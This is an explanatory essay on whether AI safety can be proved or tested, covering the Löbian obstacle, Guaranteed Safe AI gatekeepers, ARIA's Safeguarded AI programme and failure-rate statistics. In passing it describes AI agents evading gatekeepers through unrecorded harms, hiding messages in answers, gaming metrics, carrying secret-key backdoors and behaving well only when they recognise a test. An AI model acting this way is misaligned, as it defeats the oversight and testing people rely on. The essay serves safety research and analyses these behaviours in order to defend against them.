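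An AI that improves itself would have to decide whether its next version is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Small independent risks add up over many rewrites, so Yudkowsky argues that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

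Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It cannot list the successor's future actions, so it would like to reason that the successor will act only on proofs in T and will therefore act safely. This step requires that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that T cannot supply the missing premise. If □φ means "T proves φ", the theorem is:

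If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. If T could prove this for every statement S, it could prove every statement, including the false ones.

The proof uses a sentence ψ, constructed so that T proves it equivalent to (□ψ → φ). It assumes that T proves (□φ → φ) and has four steps:

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves (□ψ → φ). T also proves □ψ, because it can verify its own proofs, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves (□ψ → □φ).
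2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves (□ψ → φ).
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and hence □ψ.
4. From □ψ and step 2, T proves φ.

The agent could check each of its successor's actions in advance, but then it would gain little from building a more capable successor. It could instead give the successor a weaker formal system that it can prove reliable, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in a logical setting, but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. Limiting computing power does not by itself avoid the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded time and memory.

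Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, because they can be highly confident that T is reliable without proving it. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, relying on high confidence may bring back the risk that proof was supposed to remove, because small independent doubts about each generation add up, whereas a single doubt about shared axioms does not grow with each generation.

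Despite the Löbian obstacle, people can still verify each successor themselves with an outside tool, though they have to trust that tool on other grounds, as users of seL4 trust the small core of its proof checker. The obstacle also does not apply directly to current AI agents, because they do not choose their actions by formal proof. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the model is far from realistic AI. He compares it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which would show that the designer understood the problem but would not produce a working chess program. A commenter objected that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, and that work on any single model was unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky's case for starting with a simple problem is reasonable, but it does not show that guarantees for today's systems are impossible.

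Each theorem closes one route to a guarantee and leaves others open.

| Theorem | Assumption | What is excluded | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | One procedure must give a correct yes or no for every program | A universal safety test | Design the program with its proof, or allow the answer "don't know" |
| Undetectable backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues) | A malicious trainer, an auditor with limited computing power, and hard cryptographic problems | Clearing an untrusted model by inspection alone | Verify the training and its random numbers, or add noise to inputs |
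| Incomplete specification (Young) | Harm is external to the specification | A specification that settles every case | Forbid more than necessary, or impose physical limits |
| Costly self-verification (Young) | Worst-case instructions, and no fast method for NP-complete problems | A fast and complete check of every interpretation | Use restricted instructions and solvers that handle practical cases |
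| Löbian obstacle (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff) | The agent and its successor act only on proofs in the same formal system | A proof, within that system, that all the successor's proofs can be trusted | Use a weaker system for the successor, probabilistic reasoning or an outside checker |

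## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

Despite Rice's theorem, developers can design a system together with the evidence for its safety, and block any action that nobody can show to be safe. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for doing this. Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the name in 2024, in a paper whose 17 authors include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

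Under these proposals, an AI system suggests actions, and a separate mechanism, which advocates call a gatekeeper, allows each action only after checking it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that nobody can verify the weights of a large model. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but replies that nobody needs to. The guarantee concerns what the system's output would do according to a model of its surroundings, so the AI itself can remain a neural network that no one understands.

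### Three parts and three conditions

A gatekeeper needs a world model to predict what an action would do, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier, the procedure that checks one against the other. Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee that these parts produce, subject to three conditions:

1. The specification expresses the risks that society has agreed to accept.
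2. The verifier shows, by a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and where possible errs on the side of caution.

They also give a formal version. A policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. The world model m gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. If the specification measures the probability of a violation, the verifier V has to show that

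V(π, m) ⊆ [0, δ]

or, in words, that every value the verifier cannot exclude for that probability lies between zero and the risk budget δ. The formula contains the model m but not the world itself, and only the third condition connects the two.

Developers can build each part more or less rigorously. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
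|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: a pool of human judges; 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
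| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1 to 3: increasingly systematic tests; 4 and 5: automated searches for failures | 6 and 7: searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever; 8: the same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The ranking ignores difficulty, and nobody knows how to build some of the top entries. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, although their definition also admits guarantees that hold only as computing power grows without bound. A developer can mix levels, for instance by modelling sensors strictly and people loosely. But a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is no more trustworthy than the simulator.

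### The only path?

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made bolder claims. It argued that proof is the only path that guarantees controlled AGI, that such proof would soon be technically feasible with AI's help, and that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, a much higher standard than persuading a judge.

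Their plan is to use secure hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. They would require proofs from DNA synthesisers, stop data centres from running an AI program without a safety certificate, and stop drones from taking off without a proof of safety. The deployed software would mostly not be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code that a machine can verify.

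Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a sufficiently capable AI will find any weakness that exists, but that even the most capable AI cannot do what is impossible. The second claim is certainly true. But even if proof is the only way to guarantee safety, a guarantee may not be possible.

Their examples of easy specifications also show how much a specification can leave out. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a computer could meet this specification and still let the thief in. They set aside harder requirements, such as not driving humanity extinct, until the easier ones are solved.

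Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim, although Tegmark and Omohundro are among them. They accept that other routes to a guarantee may exist, such as extracting readable rules from a neural network and proving those safe, and they recommend funding weaker methods alongside their own.

### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

A gatekeeper with a wrong world model may approve a disastrous action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) seeks a bound on the probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which model is right. Suppose there are several candidate models and one of them is true. A majority vote among them may go against the true model. Using the highest estimate of harm from any candidate avoids this problem, because the true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate.

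Pure pessimism would block almost everything, because someone can always invent a theory on which an action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory τ by how plausible the data D make it, using Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Each theory's weight is proportional to its plausibility before the data multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. For a proposed action, the gatekeeper multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as its bound.

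| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 0.03 |

Theory C has the largest product, so the bound is 60 per cent. The weighted average of the three predictions is about 5.6 per cent. If the limit were 10 per cent, a gatekeeper that used the average would allow the action and the cautious one would block it. If further data raised A's weight to 99.89 per cent and left B with 0.1 per cent and C with 0.01 per cent, A would have the largest product. The bound would then fall to 0.1 per cent, and the cautious gatekeeper would allow the action.

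Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the cautious theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the simpler version of the theorem, the observations must be independent samples from an unchanging source. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed. If C were true but early data happened to favour A, the weights could briefly look like the second set above, and the gatekeeper would use a bound of 0.1 per cent when the true chance of harm was 60 per cent.

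An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent samples. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound for this case, but all their bounds hold only with some probability, which is generally lower for tighter bounds.

The true theory must also be among the candidates. If it is missing, the weight shifts to the theories that predict the data best, and these could still be wrong about a kind of harm that has never happened.

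With this method, the system learns about harm from data, so nobody has to write down a definition of it, but Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how to build a process that supplies the data. They also describe how an agent could get round such a gatekeeper. If the system relies on a record of whether harm occurred, the agent can look for unusual states in which harm occurs but is not recorded.

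### A controller for a power grid

Ammann names electrical grids as a good use of the approach, and a simplified grid shows why. Suppose an AI controller must keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Let x be the difference between the present frequency and 50 hertz. Each second the controller shifts the frequency by an amount u, at most 0.15 hertz in either direction, while changes in supply and demand shift it by an amount d:

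x(next) = x + u + d

Engineers cannot predict d, but suppose they have established that it never exceeds 0.1 hertz in either direction. The model then allows every value of d within that range, without assigning probabilities to them. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that can happen and many things that never will.

The gatekeeper follows two rules:

1. If the AI's proposal would bring x + u to within 0.4 hertz of zero, it goes ahead.
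2. Otherwise, a simple backup controller moves the frequency 0.15 hertz towards 50, or exactly to 50 if it is closer than that.

Under the first rule, the frequency ends at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 hertz from 50. Under the second, it starts at most 0.5 hertz away, the backup brings it to within 0.35, and d can then push it as far as 0.45. So if the frequency is within its limits now, it will be within them a second later and, by the same argument, at every later second. The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses u.

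Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next step or two. A check that looks one second ahead can protect the grid indefinitely, as long as the backup works and the range for d is right. This answers the complaint that guarantees over short periods are useless.

The range may be wrong. If the sudden loss of a large power station shifted the frequency by 0.3 hertz, the frequency could end up 0.7 hertz from 50. Ammann and her co-authors recommend run-time monitoring, which compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to the backup when the two disagree. A monitor would detect the jump, which would help if the frequency had been near 50 hertz beforehand, but if it had been near the limit, the violation would already have happened. Engineers could instead bound the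 chance of such a jump. A chance of one in a billion per second comes to about 3 per cent a year.

A real grid has far more variables, and people may not be able to find a short proof by hand. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the British research programme she directs, suggests training neural networks to find certificates, which are compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so the network that found it does not need to be trustworthy.

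### An agent that runs a company's correspondence

Now suppose a company has a general agent handle its correspondence. The agent answers complaints, chases debts, negotiates with suppliers and offers refunds. Some entries for the three parts are easy to write, but others stay blank.

| Part | Grid controller | Correspondence agent: filled in | Correspondence agent: blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The frequency equation and a range for d | The mail server, the address book and the payment system | What readers will believe and do |
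| Specification | Between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz | No customer file goes to an unlisted address; no refund above £500 without approval | No letter deceives, manipulates or leads to serious harm |
| Verifier | The proof in two cases | A proof that the mail and payment software enforces these rules | Tests and human judgement, without a sound bound |

The filled entries all concern software around the agent, which engineers already know how to verify. They would prevent some expensive mistakes, but the entries that concern people are blank.

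Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, which is how the grid model treats d. But a reader might do almost anything after receiving a letter, including something terrible after a routine refusal. If the set contains every possible response, the gatekeeper must block every letter. If it leaves some out, somebody has to show that those responses never happen or are rare enough, and no science of human behaviour can establish that for letters in general.

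A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by any message shorter than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

That suggestion built on Ammann's answer to the worry that an AI might hide a harmful message inside a correct answer. She would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for some mathematical problems, but a letter can be correctly worded in many ways. Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry. If the company approved 1,024 (2¹⁰) standard replies, each choice could carry 10 bits, and a hundred letters a day could carry 1,000. This would limit hidden messages, but the company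 would no longer have a general agent, because the AI could only select form letters.

A measurable substitute for the missing specification might require that no more than one letter in a thousand produces a complaint. The agent could meet this target by making complaints difficult to submit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that works well in normal use may stop working once someone optimises for it. A more capable agent will be better at finding ways to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose, so it needs a more accurate specification.

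Ammann concedes most of this. She does not think the approach is promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain in which to specify safety formally. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well, that have no chaotic dynamics, and that don't depend much on what particular individuals do. She hopes that many narrow applications will together cover a wide area.

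### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes and answers, argues that a proof concerns symbols and can never guarantee anything about the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover the descent itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

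Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a cautious enough model still supports useful conclusions about the world. The grid example supports her view, because its proof covers a physical quantity as well as the code. To extend the Mars proof in the same way, engineers would need reliable limits on wind, terrain and the parachute's behaviour. They may be able to establish some of these limits, since all three obey known physics and no adversary is involved.

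Dickson also objects that a prover would need detailed data about the initial state of the world, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. Ammann's reply is convincing for many engineered systems, because proving that a system stays within a limit usually doesn't require exact data, as an exact prediction would. If the grid's frequency sensor could be wrong by 0.02 hertz, the gatekeeper could accept proposals up to 0.38 hertz instead of 0.4, and the proof would still hold. In a chaotic system, however, a tiny error grows quickly until the range of possible outcomes is too wide to be useful, which is one reason Ammann excludes such systems.

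Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about threats such as engineered viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that this confuses a precise prediction with a safe limit. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she writes, scientists would need to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and model their interaction within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If none of these interactions can get the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

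This is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, partly because Ammann has narrowed the harm to infection of humans. A virus that destroyed crops could pass the test and cause a famine. Ammann says her wider plan for biological defence is still beyond current capabilities.

Omohundro narrows the problem further in a comment on Ammann's reply. He says that he and Tegmark wanted a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and a gatekeeper to ensure that the synthesiser made nothing else, rather than a machine to work out which sequences are safe. Their 2023 paper did call for designs to be "provably safe for humans", so critics had some reason to read it more broadly. A list of permitted sequences excludes anything unfamiliar, which a list of known pathogens would not, but the board still has to judge the biology without a proof.

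This is what Hatfield-Dodds means when he says that advocates have moved the problem around without solving it. He would have to be convinced that the world model matches reality, and he thinks researchers would do better to identify threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so outsiders can challenge them. Developers can also reuse the model for later systems.

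Replacing one problem with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier. In the grid example, engineers need to know how far the frequency can shift in a second, which they can measure, instead of what an opaque neural network will do. For the correspondence agent, they need to predict how any reader will react to any letter, which is at least as hard as determining whether the agent is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that accurate world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they reason that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate model can exist. But a gatekeeper's model has to cover every harmful plan, not just the one an attacker needs to succeed. The AI's predictions might also take a form that no person could audit.

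Ammann's examples vary in strength. One is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody had certified a limit on its error, as Ammann acknowledges, and a safety guarantee needs such a limit. The example therefore shows only that a crude model can be good enough to win points.

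The most damaging criticism comes in another comment on Ammann's reply, evidently by Hatfield-Dodds. He complains that advocates restrict the approach to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of current and near-future AI when they argue that it is important, though he notes that different people often make the two arguments. He calls the idea that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible" and the whole agenda "vaporware", though he would love to see a demonstration. He approves of run-time monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who has a guarantee.

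That last point is too harsh. A guarantee that depends on a model gives engineers a good reason to keep checking the model, as the grid example shows. The complaint about shifting domains is harder to answer. Ammann presents the approach as a way to contain AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly and still get useful work from them. A gatekeeper could do this for a system that schedules power stations but, given the limits she describes, not for one that people want to talk to. Another commenter thought it unfair to call a paper less than a year old "vaporware", and pointed to the projects that a British agency was funding to test the approach.

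### What became of Safeguarded AI

That agency was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple directed the programme, Safeguarded AI. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has backed the programme with £59 million.

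In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a large part of the plan. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading general model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification that any AI system could use.

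This bears on another of Dickson's objections, that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with the harder work of modelling and specification. AI has exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, which favours the optimists about proof-writing. But the programme's experience suggests that modelling still takes a great deal of human effort. One of its teams, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to help it build mathematical models and find the best uses for them.

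ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications too, although existing projects could finish. It had wanted to show that guarded deployment would be much less risky than the usual chat interface. This depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, since a gatekeeper offers little protection from a model that people can also use without one. ARIA concluded that events had ruled out that possibility.

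Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and in her May 2026 thesis she judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity. In a funding call open until 1 July 2026, it sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew.

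ARIA changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, before the full demonstrations had taken place, so the change does not refute the original proposal. But it does move the programme towards the kind of verification that critics already accepted. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one participant called better software security "great" but "not really an AI safety agenda". Others answered that developers need secure computers to contain an AI and to stop rivals from stealing it. Both sides have a point, because verified infrastructure would make some catastrophes less likely, whichever AI systems exist, but developers cannot use it to predict how a particular general agent will behave.

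The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann lists several questions she has yet to work out, including how much AI can help with formal methods. She thinks this still depends on how well aligned and reliable the AI is, even though a checker examines its proofs. She explains that as AI agents do more of the proving, people will rely more on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, and will have to audit these most carefully. In the grid example, a reviewer could leave the proof to a machine but would still need to check whether d really stays within 0.1 hertz and whether equipment connected to the grid is safe at 50.5 hertz.

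## What testing can show about rare catastrophes

The developers of the agent that handles a company's correspondence would have to rely on tests and human judgement for everything their proofs leave out. Suppose the agent writes a thousand letters in a trial and none causes serious harm. The trial supports a definite claim about later letters, but a much weaker one than most people would guess.

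### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure on any one task, and suppose that the tasks are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

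Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a thousand harmless letters, the rule of three lets the company claim with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of harm is no more than about 3 in 1,000 per letter. If it sends a hundred letters a day, it could still send a harmful one every three or four days.

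The same rule gives the amount of clean testing that a claim requires.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most one in 1,000 per task | 3,000 tasks |
| At most one in a million per task | 3 million tasks |
| At most one in a billion per hour, as in the aviation rule | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| At most one in a trillion per step | 3 trillion steps, or about 95,000 years at one step per second |

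One failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the developer repairs the fault, the result is strictly speaking a new system, and the test count restarts from zero.

The 95 per cent figure means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would show one or more failures at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the system's failure rate is within the bound, which also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

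AI developers can test much faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies could get through three million one-minute conversations in 50 hours, but three million week-long projects would take them 57 years. Developers also need a way to detect failures in the results. If an automatic judge detects only half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many tests, and if it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Testers also cannot let a real catastrophe happen and count it, so they have to count simulated disasters or lesser harms and argue that these are good substitutes.

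### A million years of testing

At NASA, Butler and Finelli worked out the consequences for critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight computer that may have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If a computer only just met this standard, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running, they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

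Extrapolating from bugs already fixed, which some engineers hoped would save time, still requires impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the data, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

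Testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure only 3.6-fold. It also cites large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that patches its model whenever someone finds a new way round the safeguards should expect a similar pattern. A patch can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, but most mathematical models of testing and repair assume that every repair works.

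Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a month, which testers can check in a tenth of a second, could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing. An AI that occasionally answers one narrow question might qualify, but a general agent does not, because its tasks are long and depend on a lot of context.

Self-driving cars are an example of what testing can show when failures are more common. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the formula behind the rule of three to calculate how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate a death rate of that size to within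 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has since driven almost the first of these distances. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, but had still not driven enough to assess fatal crashes separately. At the human rate, about three people would die over that distance. Waymo's miles included at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the news site Tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so the comparison has to include this one, even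 though few people would blame the Waymo. If it was the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are much more common. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That figure depends on how the company estimates what human drivers would have done, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman's warning that unusual cases can get too little weight in such summaries. But the insurers' research institute, IIHS, independently found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles. Testing therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it hasn't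 settled the claim about deaths. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer than fatal car crashes, so developers will have even less data on them.

### What the tester believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that people usually want, the chance that the system will go on working. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate was before testing, and updates it on the results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider somebody who regards every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours of clean running, this person's probability of at least t more clean hours is

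t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million.

An engineer with more favourable prior beliefs will reach a more favourable conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million. One set of prior beliefs that leads to this conclusion already gives a 45.8 per cent chance of a million failure-free hours, and another gives 49.9 per cent. The tests raise these figures to 50 per cent, so the engineer held almost all of the final confidence before testing began.

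That can be rational, since some priors have good grounds. An engineer who designs a bridge for twice the expected load can be confident that it will hold a normal load, because physics describes how stress increases with weight. Software usually has no quantity like load that predicts failure. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary. Language models can fail this way too, since rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer.

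Developers can also appeal to their record. Suppose a company's method either succeeds or fails with each new product, always with the same unknown probability of success. For someone who starts with no idea of that probability, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success after n successes in n attempts as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe, the formula gives about a 92 per cent chance that the eleventh will not cause one either. Anthropic includes experience with earlier models among its reasons for thinking severe misalignment "very unlikely", and that experience deserves some weight. But the formula treats the new model as one more of the same kind, and Yudkowsky objects that a far more capable model may not be.

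Proofs can supply a better prior. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recommend separating the probability that a system is perfect from its failure rate if it is imperfect. Good design and proof are mainly evidence that the system is perfect. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that a sandbox has no flaw of a given kind can claim at least a 99 per cent chance that no such flaw will cause a failure, however long the sandbox runs. No amount of failure-free operation could justify that claim on its own. But with 1 per cent of doubt remaining, the claim does not come close to showing that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion.

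Littlewood and Strigini also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of trials was less often the main limit. The concern was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that judged the results was correct. They rejected the view, attributed to them by others, that no one could ever support a claim of a failure probability below some fixed level, such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

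### When tests differ from use

Every calculation so far assumes that the trials resemble the system's actual use. Suppose a model fails on one in ten million ordinary requests but on one in 1,000 requests of some unusual kind. In testing, one request in 10,000 is unusual. After release, people learn that the model is good at these unusual tasks, and the share of such requests rises to one in 100.

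| | In testing | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unusual requests | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
| Overall failure rate | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of passing three million tests without a failure | 55% | Practically zero |

The model would probably pass a test meant to show a failure rate below one in a million, then fail at ten times that rate in use. The cause would be distribution shift, a change in the mix of situations that a system faces. In a mild example from self-driving, the IIHS study found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but 4 per cent more in Austin.

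A developer can update the mix of test requests by using recent requests from real users. Attackers are harder to represent because they change their requests in response to the defences. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update on safeguards that sophisticated attackers got past models' protections about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed around 7 per cent of the time, perhaps thousands of times the rate for ordinary users.

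Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities by failing to draw them out, a problem they call under-elicitation. If a model solves a dangerous task one time in fifty, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail, but a user who tries a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Better instructions and tools can also raise the success rate, so OpenAI treats a one-time test result as only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers may be unable to find some abilities at all, such as those hidden behind a backdoor that responds only to a secret key.

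### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes recognise a test from an implausible scenario or a familiar style of question, and this evaluation awareness may change what they do. Testers of conventional software do not have to worry that it will behave better because it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, so they can miss cases in which the model recognises a test without writing it down.

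The effect of a 20.6 per cent awareness rate on the statistics depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a fifth of them at random and behaves perfectly in those. The other four-fifths are still informative, and the bound rises only from 3 ÷ n to 3.75 ÷ n. But suppose it recognises only the tests that offer it a chance to escape or to sabotage its developer, because these look the most contrived. They might make up just 1 per cent of all tests, yet the developer would learn nothing about escape or sabotage from the clean results. A developer therefore needs to know how awareness varies between kinds of test, and particularly how common it is in tests of behaviour the model has most reason to hide.

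Training against bad behaviour could make test results less reliable. If a developer punishes every lapse it catches in testing, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Both would improve the score equally. Realistic tests help to distinguish the two, as does monitoring after release, though by then the model can do real damage.

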